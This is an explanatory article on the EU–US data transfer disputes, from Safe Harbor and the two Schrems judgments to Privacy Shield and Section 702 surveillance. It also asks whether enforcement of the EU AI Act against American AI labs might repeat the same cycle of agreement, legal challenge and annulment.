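# EU–US data transfer disputes and the enforcement of the EU AI Act on American labs

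## The two disputes and the legal terms they use

The EU–US data transfer disputes are a series of court cases and negotiations over whether companies may send Europeans' personal data to the United States. Since 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has made three agreements with the US government to allow these transfers. The EU's top court struck down the first, Safe Harbor, in 2015 and the second, Privacy Shield, in 2020. The third, the Data Privacy Framework (DPF), has been in force since July 2023 and is also being challenged.

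The other dispute is much newer. The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, puts duties on companies that develop large AI models, and most of the leading developers are American. Those duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. This made Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). In both disputes, American companies have to follow EU law, the US government tends to take their side, and the Commission negotiates with Washington about rules that it is also supposed to uphold. It is unclear whether the AI rules will go through the same rounds of lawsuits and compromise as the data agreements did.

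### Why EU law restricts sending data abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people rights over data about them and gives national regulators the power to enforce those rights. A company could escape both by moving the data to a server in a country with no such law, so the GDPR has a chapter on transfers. In *Facebook Ireland and Schrems*, the July 2020 judgment that ended Privacy Shield, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the chapter as intended to continue that protection after the data has left the EU.

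That case came from a complaint by Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user. Facebook's Irish subsidiary sent some or all of his data to its American parent's servers, and he argued that US authorities could access it there. The Court held that the GDPR covers such commercial transfers even if a foreign government's security services may process the data afterwards. The rest of the dispute depends on that holding, because the main complaint against the United States has always been about government surveillance.

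The easiest way to make transfers lawful is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough for data to go there without further safeguards. According to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*, the Commission proposes the decision, the European Data Protection Board (the body that brings together the national regulators) gives an opinion on it, representatives of the member states approve it, and the Commission adopts it. After that, sending data to the country is legally much like sending it from France to Germany. Japan, Switzerland, Israel, Uruguay and the United Kingdom are among the countries on the list. The United States is also listed, but only for commercial organisations that have joined the DPF.

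The test for adequacy is essential equivalence. Foreign protection need not be identical to the EU's, but it must be equivalent in substance, whether through the country's own laws or its international commitments. The Commission must examine government access to data as well as commercial privacy rules. This puts the Commission in an odd position with the United States, because it negotiates a text with Washington and must then certify, as a finding of law, that the result meets a standard it cannot lower in negotiations.

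Where no adequacy decision exists, most companies use standard contractual clauses. These are contract terms that the European Commission has approved in advance, under which the recipient abroad promises to protect the data. Companies can use the clauses without a regulator's permission but may not alter the core text. The Commission's *New Standard Contractual Clauses* cites a 2019 industry survey in which 88% of respondents named the clauses as their top method for sending data abroad.

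The clauses' weakness is that a contract between two companies does not bind a government. The Court accepted this in 2020 but still upheld the clauses, on the same day that it struck down Privacy Shield. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020) explains that the clauses provide a way to stop transfers when the required protection is missing. The two companies must check before any transfer whether the destination country respects the required level of protection. If the recipient finds that it cannot comply, it must tell the exporter, who must then suspend the transfer or end the contract. If the exporter does neither, the national regulator must stop the transfer. Since 2021, the parties have also had to document their checks in a "transfer impact assessment", and recipients have had to challenge unlawful government requests.

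So the clauses have to meet the same standard of essential equivalence as an adequacy decision, and the same American surveillance law applies to data transferred under them. A court can invalidate an adequacy decision for everyone in a single judgment, but stopping transfers under the clauses requires a regulator willing to act against a particular company, or a company willing to stop on its own.

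### Section 702 and the EU Charter

The American law at the centre of the dispute is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress enacted in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the process. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and can approve surveillance under it for up to a year. The government then directs communications providers to help. No judge reviews individual targets under Section 702, whereas the older parts of the Act normally require a judge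 to find probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

Agencies use the provision to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), and a company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

The conflict is with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. Article 7 protects private life and communications, Article 8 protects personal data, and Article 47 gives anyone whose rights have been violated an effective remedy before an independent tribunal. Governments may limit the rights in Articles 7 and 8, including for security, but the limits must be strictly necessary, and the law that permits the intrusion must itself set clear and precise rules for how far it can go.

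Section 702 failed this test in 2020. The Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that the American surveillance court checks whether a programme aims at foreign intelligence, but not whether the agencies properly target individuals under it. The Court found that Section 702 sets no limits on the power it confers and provides no guarantees for non-Americans. A presidential directive restrained the agencies, but the US government conceded, in answer to a question from the Court, that it gave people no rights they could enforce against the authorities in court. That concession was much of the reason Section 702 failed under Article 47. The Court raised the same objection to Executive Order 12333, a presidential order under which agencies collect data without compelling companies to provide it.

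Whether the conflict persists is now disputed. President Biden issued an executive order in 2022 to answer the Court's objections, and in September 2025 the EU's lower court accepted that the order did so.

Section 702 was repealed automatically on 12 June 2026 because Congress failed to renew it, though surveillance under existing court orders may continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew it before the new Congress sits, while opponents wanted major reforms first. Neither outcome should be expected to settle the European complaint. The opponents most want to require a warrant before officials search the collected material for Americans' information, which would not help European users. In case the surveillance power runs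 out, two Republican committee chairmen have already urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

### Two routes to the EU courts

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, consists of two courts. The lower one, the General Court, hears most cases that individuals and companies bring against EU institutions. The higher one, called simply the Court of Justice, hears appeals from the General Court on points of law only and answers questions from national judges.

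The direct route is the annulment action, a lawsuit in the General Court to strike down an act of an EU institution. *Direct Actions before the General Court* (Mertel, 2023) explains that the act must be binding and intended to produce legal effects. A speech or an informal assurance therefore cannot be challenged this way. The applicant has two months to sue and, if the act is not addressed to them, must also show a close enough connection to it. If the applicant wins, the act is void and the institution must take whatever measures the judgment requires.

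Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, brought an annulment action against the DPF, and the General Court dismissed it in September 2025. Nash (2025) points out in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* that the judges could review only whether the Commission's decision was lawful when it was adopted in July 2023, so the case did not cover how the American safeguards had worked since then or whether they had stopped working.

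The indirect route is the preliminary reference, a question on the meaning or validity of EU law that a national court sends to the Court of Justice. Individuals cannot bring a case to that court themselves, so they have to start at home. In a transfer case, someone complains to the national data protection authority, and the complaint, or a lawsuit about it, reaches a national court. If the judge doubts that the adequacy decision is valid, the judge asks Luxembourg. The Court of Justice answers the question and the national court then decides the actual dispute. (The General Court now takes some references too, in a few technical fields such as air passenger compensation.)

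This indirect route is necessary because an adequacy decision binds every authority in every member state until the Court declares it invalid. A regulator who thinks the decision is wrong must still apply it, but can examine the complaint independently and, if it seems well founded, ask a national court to refer the question to the Court. This is slow, but the two-month deadline for suing directly doesn't apply to somebody who could never have done so. Nash also expects a future case of this kind to consider how the American safeguards have worked in practice. The Court struck down both Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield in cases that reached it this way.

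### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act covers subjects from social scoring to medical devices, but the relevant rules here are those on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. As a rough guide, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

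Under Article 53, whose current text appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of any such model must do four things:

- keep technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or to national authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
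- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and honouring rights holders' opt-outs from having their work mined for data;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on the AI Office's template.

Developers who openly release a model with its weights are exempt from both documentation duties, unless it is a model with systemic risk. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, as shown in the table of duties in Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024).

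A model with systemic risk is one capable enough that its provider has extra safety duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the marker for general-purpose models, and the Commission can designate others. Systemic risks are serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely through the products built on a model. Article 55, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, adds four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from developing, selling or using the model. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. They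 must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 sets out those four duties without numbers, so it does not fix how dangerous a model may be before its developer must hold it back, or how much testing is enough. Much of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can follow to show that they comply. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies, at least until official technical standards exist. The duties can therefore be made much stricter or looser without amending the Act.

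The Commission alone enforces the rules for AI models, through the AI Office, and it can investigate and fine. Data protection law, by contrast, is enforced by dozens of national authorities, any of which may have to act on a single user's complaint.

### The transfer cycle as a test

Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield each went through the same five steps, the transfer cycle:

1. **Agreement.** The Commission and the US government settle terms, and the Commission adopts a decision that gives them effect in EU law.
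2. **Challenge.** Somebody contests that decision before a national authority or in court.
3. **Annulment.** An EU court strikes the decision down. (Strictly, judges annul an act in a direct action and declare it invalid on a reference. The label covers both.)
4. **Continued flows.** The data keeps moving, mostly under standard contractual clauses. After the 2020 judgment the US Commerce Department even announced, as JD Supra reported, that it would go on administering Privacy Shield and processing companies' certifications.
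5. **New agreement.** The two sides negotiate a replacement, and somebody prepares to challenge it.

The AI Act contains no adequacy decisions, and a lab's duties under it do not depend on what American law provides, so the steps in the data transfer disputes need different definitions here. An agreement would be a formal act in which the Commission settles with the US government or the labs how the duties apply, such as guidelines, a revised code, or a decision accepting a company's commitments. The equivalent of continued data flows would be a lab keeping its models on the European market without meeting a disputed duty.

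The AI Act would be following the cycle if the Commission made such a settlement, an EU court struck it down, the models stayed available anyway, and the Commission then negotiated new terms. A settlement and a lawsuit alone would be weak evidence of this, because big companies regularly contest EU decisions and often lose.

Several outcomes would count against it. The courts might uphold the Commission and the provider might comply. A lab might withdraw a model from Europe, which would actually stop the flow. The EU's legislators might compromise by rewriting the duties without a court forcing them to. Or the AI Office might quietly be lenient with everyone. That could weaken the rules more than any judgment would, but without a binding act the courts would have nothing to annul, and the cycle would not get past its first step.

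Schrems went to court because he thought the Commission had been too lenient, and his victories raised the standard that the next agreement had to meet. A lab that sued over an AI Act decision would be arguing that the Commission had been too strict, and its victory could weaken protection even if the sequence of events were the same. Any count of the steps therefore also has to record which side brought the case.

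The Court struck down Safe Harbor after fifteen years and Privacy Shield after four. The model rules had been enforceable for only four months by December 2026, so the lack of a judgment by then is not evidence for either side.

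## Safe Harbor and the first Schrems judgment, 2000–2015

The first transfer agreement was a response to the Data Protection Directive, the EU privacy law that preceded the GDPR. From October 1998 the directive barred companies from sending personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately. The United States had no general privacy law, only a mix of sector-by-sector statutes, regulation and self-regulation, and American companies were unsure whether they could keep receiving European data. The Commission and the US government agreed on a scheme that companies could join individually. On 21 July 2000 the US Commerce Department published a set of privacy principles, and five days later the Commission adopted Decision 2000/520, under which any American company that signed up to the principles was treated as protecting data adequately.

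The European Parliament had wanted better remedies for individuals before the Commission approved Safe Harbor. The legal news service Out-Law reported at the time that Parliament did not claim the Commission would be exceeding its powers, and the Commission went ahead.

### How Safe Harbor worked

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 July 2000 pursuant to Directive 95/46/EC* (2000) set out seven principles: notice, choice, onward transfer, security, data integrity, access and enforcement. A company had to tell people why it was collecting their data. It had to let them opt out before it passed the data to a third party or used it for an incompatible purpose, and for sensitive data, such as medical records, it needed their explicit consent.

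A company joined Safe Harbor by self-certification. One of its officers sent the Commerce Department a letter describing its privacy policy, the company publicly declared that it followed the principles, and the department added it to a public list. The company had to renew the certification every year. The department checked the paperwork, but nobody audited what the company did with the data.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was the main enforcer. It does not enforce European privacy law, but it can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which include publicly promising to follow the principles and then breaking them. Banks and telecoms companies could not join Safe Harbor because the FTC had no jurisdiction over them.

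Safe Harbor membership grew from 400 companies in 2004 to 3,246 in September 2013, according to the European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013). About 60% of members had 250 employees or fewer, and about half used the scheme for data on their own European staff. The review also describes light enforcement. The FTC received no complaints in the first ten years. It then began looking for violations itself and brought ten cases from 2009. Most were against companies that still claimed membership after letting their certification lapse, but the cases also included Google and Facebook. About one in ten companies that claimed membership was not on the current list. As far as the Commission knew, no European regulator had used its power to suspend transfers to a member.

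The exception for national security mattered more than any of this. Companies could depart from the principles as far as national security, public interest or law enforcement required, and the Commerce Department had stated in an annex that they must obey US law wherever it conflicted with the principles. The principles also did not bind the US government itself, so while Safe Harbor gave Europeans some protection against careless American companies, it gave them essentially none against American intelligence agencies.

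### Snowden and the complaint against Facebook

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified files that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had taken from the agency. The files revealed global surveillance of internet and telephone communications. Under one programme, PRISM, the NSA used Section 702 to collect data from large internet companies. That November the European Commission found that all the companies involved appeared to be members of Safe Harbor, which made the scheme one of the "conduits" through which US intelligence reached European data.

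Schrems, then a law student, complained to the Irish Data Protection Commissioner on 25 June 2013. He chose Ireland because European users' contracts are with Facebook's Irish subsidiary, and he asked the regulator to stop that subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. He argued that US law gave no meaningful protection against state surveillance once the data had arrived. In the Irish High Court's *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner (No.2)* (2014), the judge remarked that the complaint was hardly about Facebook's own behaviour.

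The commissioner, Billy Hawkes, agreed to investigate 22 other complaints from Schrems but refused this one. In letters of July 2013 he classed it as "frivolous and vexatious", which in the Irish statute meant only that it could not succeed in law. He reasoned that Schrems had no evidence that the NSA had accessed his own data, and that Irish law required the regulator to follow the Commission's 2000 decision that Safe Harbor provided adequate protection.

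Other regulators split on the same question. Luxembourg's regulator cleared Microsoft and Skype after a similar complaint. Germany's regulators declared in July 2013 that there was a "substantial likelihood" that companies were violating the Safe Harbor principles, wording close to the test in Decision 2000/520 for suspending a transfer. That test was awkward to use against surveillance because it depended on whether a company was breaking the principles, and a company handing over data under US law could invoke the national security exception.

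Schrems took Hawkes to the Irish High Court, where Mr Justice Gerard Hogan ruled on 18 June 2014 in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner*. Hogan rejected the first reason for refusing to investigate. He held that Schrems did not have to prove that the NSA had read his data, because the right would mean little if security agencies could routinely look at people's data. The evidence suggested to Hogan that they did so on a "mass and undifferentiated" basis. If Irish law alone had applied, Hawkes would have had to investigate, because the Irish constitution protects the home and surveillance of that kind reaches into conversations there.

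But EU law governed the point, and under it Hogan sided with the regulator. He credited Hawkes with "scrupulous steadfastness" to the directive and the 2000 decision. He also thought there was much to be said for the view that events had overtaken Safe Harbor, according to The Irish Times' *High Court ruling opens way to bigger victory for activists*. One of those events was that the Charter, with its right to data protection, had become binding in 2009. Hogan therefore asked the Court of Justice whether a national regulator was absolutely bound by the Commission's finding or could investigate in light of later events.

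### What the Commission was asking Washington to change

By then the Commission was trying to repair the agreement. In November 2013 it published 13 recommendations, and it wanted remedies by the summer of 2014 (The Next Web, 2013). Talks with the US government began in January 2014.

| Recommendations | Subject | Main requests in the review |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Transparency | Companies publish their privacy policies and the privacy terms of subcontracts; the Commerce Department clearly flags lapsed members |
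| 5–7 | Redress | Companies link to a dispute resolution body; complaining becomes affordable (some bodies charged $200–250) |
| 8–11 | Enforcement | US authorities investigate a share of members without waiting for complaints and pursue false claims of membership |
| 12–13 | Access by US authorities | Companies disclose how far US law lets authorities collect the data; the US uses the security exception only where strictly necessary or proportionate |

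Eleven of the Commission's 13 recommendations concerned the behaviour of companies and the bodies overseeing them. The Commission had found in the same review that people could not get a court to examine how the surveillance programmes treated their data, yet it did not recommend giving them a way to do so. It had also concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue as it was being run, but it left the decision in force because revoking it would hurt member companies in the EU and the US.

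Some Americans thought the Commission was wrong to blame Safe Harbor. *European Commission's Safe Harbor Report Released* (Jerome, 2013) gave the view of the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. Its co-chair, Christopher Wolf, said that the review revealed no significant deficiencies and that the real worry was national security access, which Safe Harbor was never intended to address. Wolf was right about the scheme's purpose, but that did not help it in court, because Schrems was complaining that the decision let data go to the United States without dealing with government access.

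The talks had not produced a new agreement when the Court ruled, almost two years after the recommendations.

### The judgment of 6 October 2015

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015) begins with the question Hogan had asked. Sending data from Ireland to the United States is itself processing in Ireland, so the Irish regulator has authority over it. An adequacy decision binds the regulator but does not stop it from examining complaints, because the Charter gives people the right to complain to an independent authority and the Commission cannot take that right away. Hawkes therefore should have examined the complaint with due diligence. If a regulator rejects such a complaint, the complainant must be able to challenge the rejection in court.

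The Court next held that it alone could declare the Commission's decision invalid, since EU law would vary between countries if national judges could do so. Schrems had not formally challenged the validity of Safe Harbor, and Hogan had not asked about it. The Court considered the question anyway, reasoning that Schrems was in substance disputing Safe Harbor's validity and that Hogan apparently doubted it too.

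It then had to say what "adequate" meant, since the directive contained no definition. Its answer was the test of essential equivalence, because a lower standard would have made EU law easy to avoid. Whatever means a foreign country uses, they must work in practice. The Court drew several consequences for the Commission:

- It must examine the foreign country's rules and also how the country makes sure that people follow them.
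- It must check periodically whether its finding is still justified, and in any case when evidence raises a doubt.
- It has little discretion, and judges should review its decisions strictly.
- A court testing the decision must take account of what has happened since the Commission adopted it.

Without the last of these, the disclosures of 2013 would have had little bearing on a decision made in 2000.

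Governments may limit the Charter right to privacy, but no limit may destroy the "essence" of a right. The Court held that a law giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromises the essence of privacy, so security cannot justify it. It said much the same about the right to a remedy where a law gives people no legal means to see, correct or erase data about them.

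The Court invalidated Safe Harbor on a narrower ground. The Commission was required to find, with reasons, that the United States ensured adequate protection through its law or international commitments, and it had made no such finding in Decision 2000/520. It had assessed principles that bound only companies, without identifying any rules that limited government access or any effective remedy against it. FTC proceedings did not provide that remedy, because they covered commercial disputes. The Court concluded that it did not need to examine the content of the principles. It also struck down the article that restricted when regulators could suspend transfers, since the Commission had no authority to limit their powers. Without the adequacy provision and this article, the rest of the decision was invalid too.

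### Whether the Court judged American law

American critics objected that the Court of Justice of the European Union had condemned US surveillance without examining US law in detail, which is an accurate description of the judgment. The Court did not mention Section 702, the surveillance court or any limit on what the NSA could collect. It relied on Hogan's findings and the Commission's 2013 reviews for its account of American practice. Neither the US government nor Facebook submitted observations.

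The Court was reviewing a Commission decision, and it was the Commission's job to examine US law. Without the required findings, the decision would have been invalid even if American safeguards had been excellent. The Commission was also in a poor position to dispute the facts, because it had itself reported that US authorities could process transferred data beyond what was strictly necessary.

The reply is enough to defend the result, but it is a weaker defence of the passage on the essence of privacy, which many readers naturally took as a verdict on the United States. The Court did not investigate whether American surveillance amounted to generalised access, a factual question about how programmes such as PRISM selected their targets. It examined Section 702 only in 2020. In 2015 the Commission could therefore still adopt a new decision with a proper analysis of American law, though the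 Court might later reject that analysis.

### The grace period and the move to contracts

The Court gave companies no transition period, but the regulators did. In mid-October the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, declared any transfer still relying on Safe Harbor unlawful. In the same statement, reproduced in SCL's *Schrems and Safe Harbor* (2015), it gave the EU and the US until the end of January 2016 to find a solution, after which the authorities might take coordinated enforcement action. Companies could meanwhile use standard contractual clauses or binding corporate rules, which are privacy rules for transfers within a corporate group.

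Laurence Eastham, commenting for SCL, a society for technology lawyers, wondered when the regulators had gained the power to postpone the effects of a judgment. He still found the statement sensible, because the only alternative was to tell organisations to bring their data back and send no more.

The Commission took the same position on 6 November. According to the passages quoted in Statewatch's *European Commission Communication on the Transfer of Personal Data from the EU*, Safe Harbor could no longer serve as a legal basis, and companies needed to rely on the other tools until a new agreement was ready. The European Commission's *Commission issues guidance on transatlantic data transfers* (2015) set a three-month target for finishing the negotiations.

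The best evidence on whether the transfers stopped comes from Hamburg, where the data protection commissioner inspected 35 internationally active companies. Most had switched to another legal arrangement, such as the standard clauses, but some had still not done so six months after the judgment and had kept sending data with no legal basis. Fortune's *Why German Regulators Fined Adobe and Unilever Over U.S. Data Transfers* (2016) lists fines of €8,000 for Adobe, €9,000 for the juice maker Punica and €11,000 for Unilever. The maximum was €300,000, according to ZwillGen's *First Post-Safe Harbor Fines Issued*, but all three had put a lawful arrangement in place before the commissioner set the fines.

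In Hamburg, companies kept sending data whether or not they changed their paperwork to comply with the judgment. This fits the "continued flows" step of the transfer cycle, but 35 companies in one city is a small sample, and the inspectors checked legal arrangements and did not measure traffic. They would have missed a modest fall in volume, or a larger one among small firms without lawyers.

Data flows could continue after the 2015 judgment because companies could already use standard contractual clauses and binding corporate rules instead of Safe Harbor. In 2013 the European Commission had cited a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, which estimated that a serious disruption to data flows would cost the EU 0.8% to 1.3% of its GDP. The study assumed that companies would lose all three legal routes, but the judgment removed only Safe Harbor.

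But the clauses did not restrict the surveillance. The Working Party had warned in its October statement that existing transfer tools did not solve this problem, and Johannes Caspar, the Hamburg commissioner, said that regulators would have to scrutinise the clauses too. Schrems rewrote his complaint to argue that the clauses failed to protect him even when companies complied with them. Helen Dixon, who had succeeded Hawkes, considered the complaint well founded and brought proceedings in the Irish High Court to obtain a reference to the CJEU, as Monckton Chambers' *CJEU reference from Irish High Court* recounts. The case later led the CJEU to invalidate Safe Harbor's successor, Privacy Shield, and the complaint eventually led to a fine on Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta.

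## Privacy Shield and the second Schrems judgment, 2016–2020

After the 2015 judgment, the Commission and the US government sped up the talks they had begun the year before. On 12 July 2016 the Commission adopted its second adequacy decision for the United States, which covered Privacy Shield, and the scheme opened on 1 August. Companies still took part by certifying themselves every year, and the FTC remained the main enforcer.

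The Court had struck down Safe Harbor because the Commission made no findings about American law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 12.7.2016 pursuant to Directive 95/46/EC* (2016) contains 72 numbered paragraphs on access to data by American authorities, so the dispute shifted from whether the Commission had made findings to whether they were correct.

### What Privacy Shield added

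Companies took on stricter duties. With a few exceptions, such as research and archiving, they could keep identifiable data only as long as it served the purpose they had collected it for. They could pass it to another firm only under a contract guaranteeing the same protection. They had to answer complaints within 45 days and offer free dispute resolution, and anyone still unsatisfied could go to binding arbitration. The Commerce Department promised to check companies without waiting for complaints. These changes followed the Commission's 2013 recommendations, but they did little to protect the new decision in court, because the 2015 judgment was not based on the company principles.

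For surveillance, the Commission relied mainly on Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which President Obama issued in January 2014, after the Snowden disclosures. The directive stated that foreigners also have legitimate privacy interests and required intelligence collection to be "as tailored as feasible". Agencies could still collect in bulk, meaning without an identifier such as a target's email address, when technical or operational reasons prevented targeting. They could use that material only against espionage, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, cyber threats, threats to the armed forces and related international crime.

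US officials gave written assurances, which the Commission annexed to its decision. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote that bulk collection was neither "mass" nor "indiscriminate" and that American signals intelligence affected only a fraction of internet traffic. The Commission concluded that the American rules captured the essence of necessity and proportionality, although they did not use those terms.

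In 2015 the Court had objected that the Commission identified no rules limiting government access. This time the Commission identified some, but many were a president's instructions to his own agencies, as described by those agencies. Congress had banned bulk collection under several other powers in 2015, but it had not written PPD-28's limits into Section 702. Privacy International's *A paper shield does not protect privacy* (2017) tested the draft decision against the 2015 judgment and had to rely largely on letters, because the US government had set out the safeguards there. Companies could also still depart from the privacy principles when national security required it, as under Safe Harbor.

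Privacy Shield's biggest new feature was its remedy. The Commission admitted in the decision that American courts offered Europeans little redress. Europeans had no judicial remedy against at least some surveillance powers, including those under Executive Order 12333. Even where a remedy existed, a claimant needed "standing", which roughly means showing that the surveillance had affected them personally. This is very hard when the surveillance is secret.

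The State Department created a Privacy Shield Ombudsperson. A European could complain to an authority at home, which would send the complaint to Washington through a central EU body. Complainants did not have to show that anybody had looked at their data. The Ombudsperson would then confirm that the intelligence agencies had followed American law, or had corrected any violation, without revealing whether there had been any surveillance.

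The job of Ombudsperson went to an Under Secretary of State. The EU's justice commissioner, Věra Jourová (2016), defended the mechanism against early doubts about its name, pointing to features that she believed should address them. The European Ombudsman (2016), who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, examined the draft and was still questioning in May whether "Ombudsperson" was a suitable title for such an official.

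The mechanism removed the problem of standing. But the 2015 judgment had called for legal remedies that let people see, correct or erase their data, and a letter of confirmation let them do none of these.

Two other additions addressed the Court's objections more directly, at least on paper. The Court had required periodic checks, and the Commission promised an annual review with the US authorities, followed by a public report. The Commission also listed the circumstances in which it would begin suspending Privacy Shield, such as American authorities breaking their commitments or the Ombudsperson failing to answer complaints in time. It also dropped the article that had restricted when national regulators could suspend transfers.

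### Warnings while it was in force

Donald Trump became president less than six months after Privacy Shield opened. From then until June 2019, only acting officials served as Ombudsperson. The Commission had counted supervision by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, among the safeguards, but the board had vacant seats from 2016 until 2019.

The first annual review took place in September 2017. According to the European Commission's *First annual review of the functioning of the EU–U.S. Privacy Shield* (2017), over 2,400 companies had joined, more than Safe Harbor had attracted in its first ten years. Ten Commerce Department staff reviewed the applications and returned most of them for corrections, often because companies had described their purposes too vaguely. This improved on Safe Harbor's paperwork checks. The Commission found protection still adequate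 but made ten recommendations.

In July 2018 the European Parliament voted by 303 to 223, with 29 abstentions, to demand that the Commission suspend Privacy Shield unless the United States fully complied by 1 September. In *Adequacy of the protection afforded by the EU-US Privacy Shield* (2018), Parliament argued that the Ombudsperson lacked independence and effective powers. It also wanted legally binding commitments that collection under Section 702 was not indiscriminate, and complained that Congress had left Europeans out of the extra protections it added when renewing the provision. Facebook, a Privacy Shield member, had just confirmed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly used the data of up to 2.7 million EU citizens. Parliament also warned of a growing risk that the Court would strike down the Privacy Shield decision.

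The resolution had no legal force. The National Law Review's *European Parliament Sets a Deadline for Reforming Privacy Shield* (2018) explained to worried American companies that only the Commission or the Court could end the arrangement. The September deadline passed, and the Commission left Privacy Shield in place.

In December 2018 the Commission asked the US administration to nominate a permanent Ombudsperson by 28 February 2019. It said it would otherwise consider "appropriate measures", according to Wiggin's *European Commission publishes report on the second review*. Trump nominated Keith Krach on 18 January, and the Senate confirmed him in June. The annual reviews could evidently get results when the request was modest and the administration could meet it with an appointment. The Commission set no deadline for changes to surveillance law, which were a different kind of request.

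The European Commission's *Third annual review of the functioning of the EU-U.S. Privacy Shield* (2019) ended in approval but contained a good deal of criticism. Since April 2019 the Commerce Department had been checking 30 companies a month. Privacy Shield had more than 5,000 members by then, so checking each one once would have taken nearly 14 years. The checks mostly covered formalities, such as whether a company's privacy policy was online. The FTC had concluded seven cases in the year, all involving false claims of membership and only two also involving more substantive violations. It would not tell the Commission much about its other investigations, even in anonymous form.

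The Ombudsperson's first complaint, which had arrived through the Croatian regulator, was inadmissible because it concerned events before Privacy Shield began. The Commission called its handling an "important indication" that the mechanism could do its job. That assessment was generous, because the case showed that a complaint could travel from Zagreb to Washington and back but did not test whether the Ombudsperson could make an intelligence agency correct anything. The following month, according to Agence Europe's *Ombudsperson's powers for Privacy Shield remain insufficient*, the European Data Protection Board still considered the Ombudsperson's powers largely insufficient.

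### Why the Commission kept it

The Commission publicly argued that Privacy Shield worked. Agence Europe's *Privacy Shield scheme passed its third review according to the Commission* reports its 2019 arguments that more companies had joined the scheme than had joined Safe Harbor in its whole existence, that more Europeans were using their rights, and that the United States had finally filled the vacancies. On surveillance, the Commission accepted American explanations that Section 702 collection was always targeted, through identifiers such as email addresses, and it obtained confirmation that the Trump administration had left PPD-28 unchanged.

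All of this was relevant to whether the US was keeping its promises. But the Parliament's main objection was that the promises were inadequate even if kept, and an annual compliance check couldn't resolve that.

The Commission also had practical reasons to wait. It had written the 2016 decision, so suspending it over the design of the Ombudsperson would have meant admitting that its own legal analysis was wrong. Suspension would also have hurt thousands of companies. By 2018 the question was already before the Court, in the Irish case and in an annulment action by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, and the Commission acknowledged in its third review that it might have to reassess once the Court had ruled. It is hard to prove that any of these reasons was decisive, but together they made it easier to leave the decision to the judges.

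### The judgment of 16 July 2020

The Irish High Court referred 11 questions to the EU Court of Justice in May 2018. Helen Dixon, Ireland's data protection commissioner, had brought her case about the standard contractual clauses before Privacy Shield existed. Privacy Shield became an issue partly because Facebook argued that the Commission's 2016 finding on American law was binding on her. The Irish judge doubted the finding, and the Court of Justice treated those doubts as a challenge to the finding's validity. The US government, which had submitted nothing in 2015, took part this time, as did Facebook and two industry associations.

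The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020) draws heavily on the Commission's own Privacy Shield decision for its account of American law. The Commission had noted, for example, that no judge checks individual targets under Section 702, which helped lead the Court to conclude that the law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary.

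The Court also used the American assurances as evidence against the Commission's decision. The Commission had obtained a letter from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as a safeguard. The letter explained that PPD-28 allowed bulk collection where agencies could not use an identifier tied to a target. Under Executive Order 12333, agencies could therefore access data on its way to the United States without judicial review. The Court held that this did not define the scope of bulk collection clearly and precisely enough.

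The Court was more cautious than in 2015 in one respect. It did not hold that American surveillance destroyed the essence of the right to privacy, and it expressly found it unnecessary to decide that point first, because failing the test of strict necessity was enough.

American critics fairly objected to the Court's statement that Section 702 indicates no limits on the power it confers. The statute covers only foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad, and only for foreign intelligence. The Commission had also described internal procedures under which two senior NSA analysts approved each target. But this does not undermine the Court's stricter point that the Charter requires clear limits in the law itself, so careful internal practice cannot make up for a broad statute.

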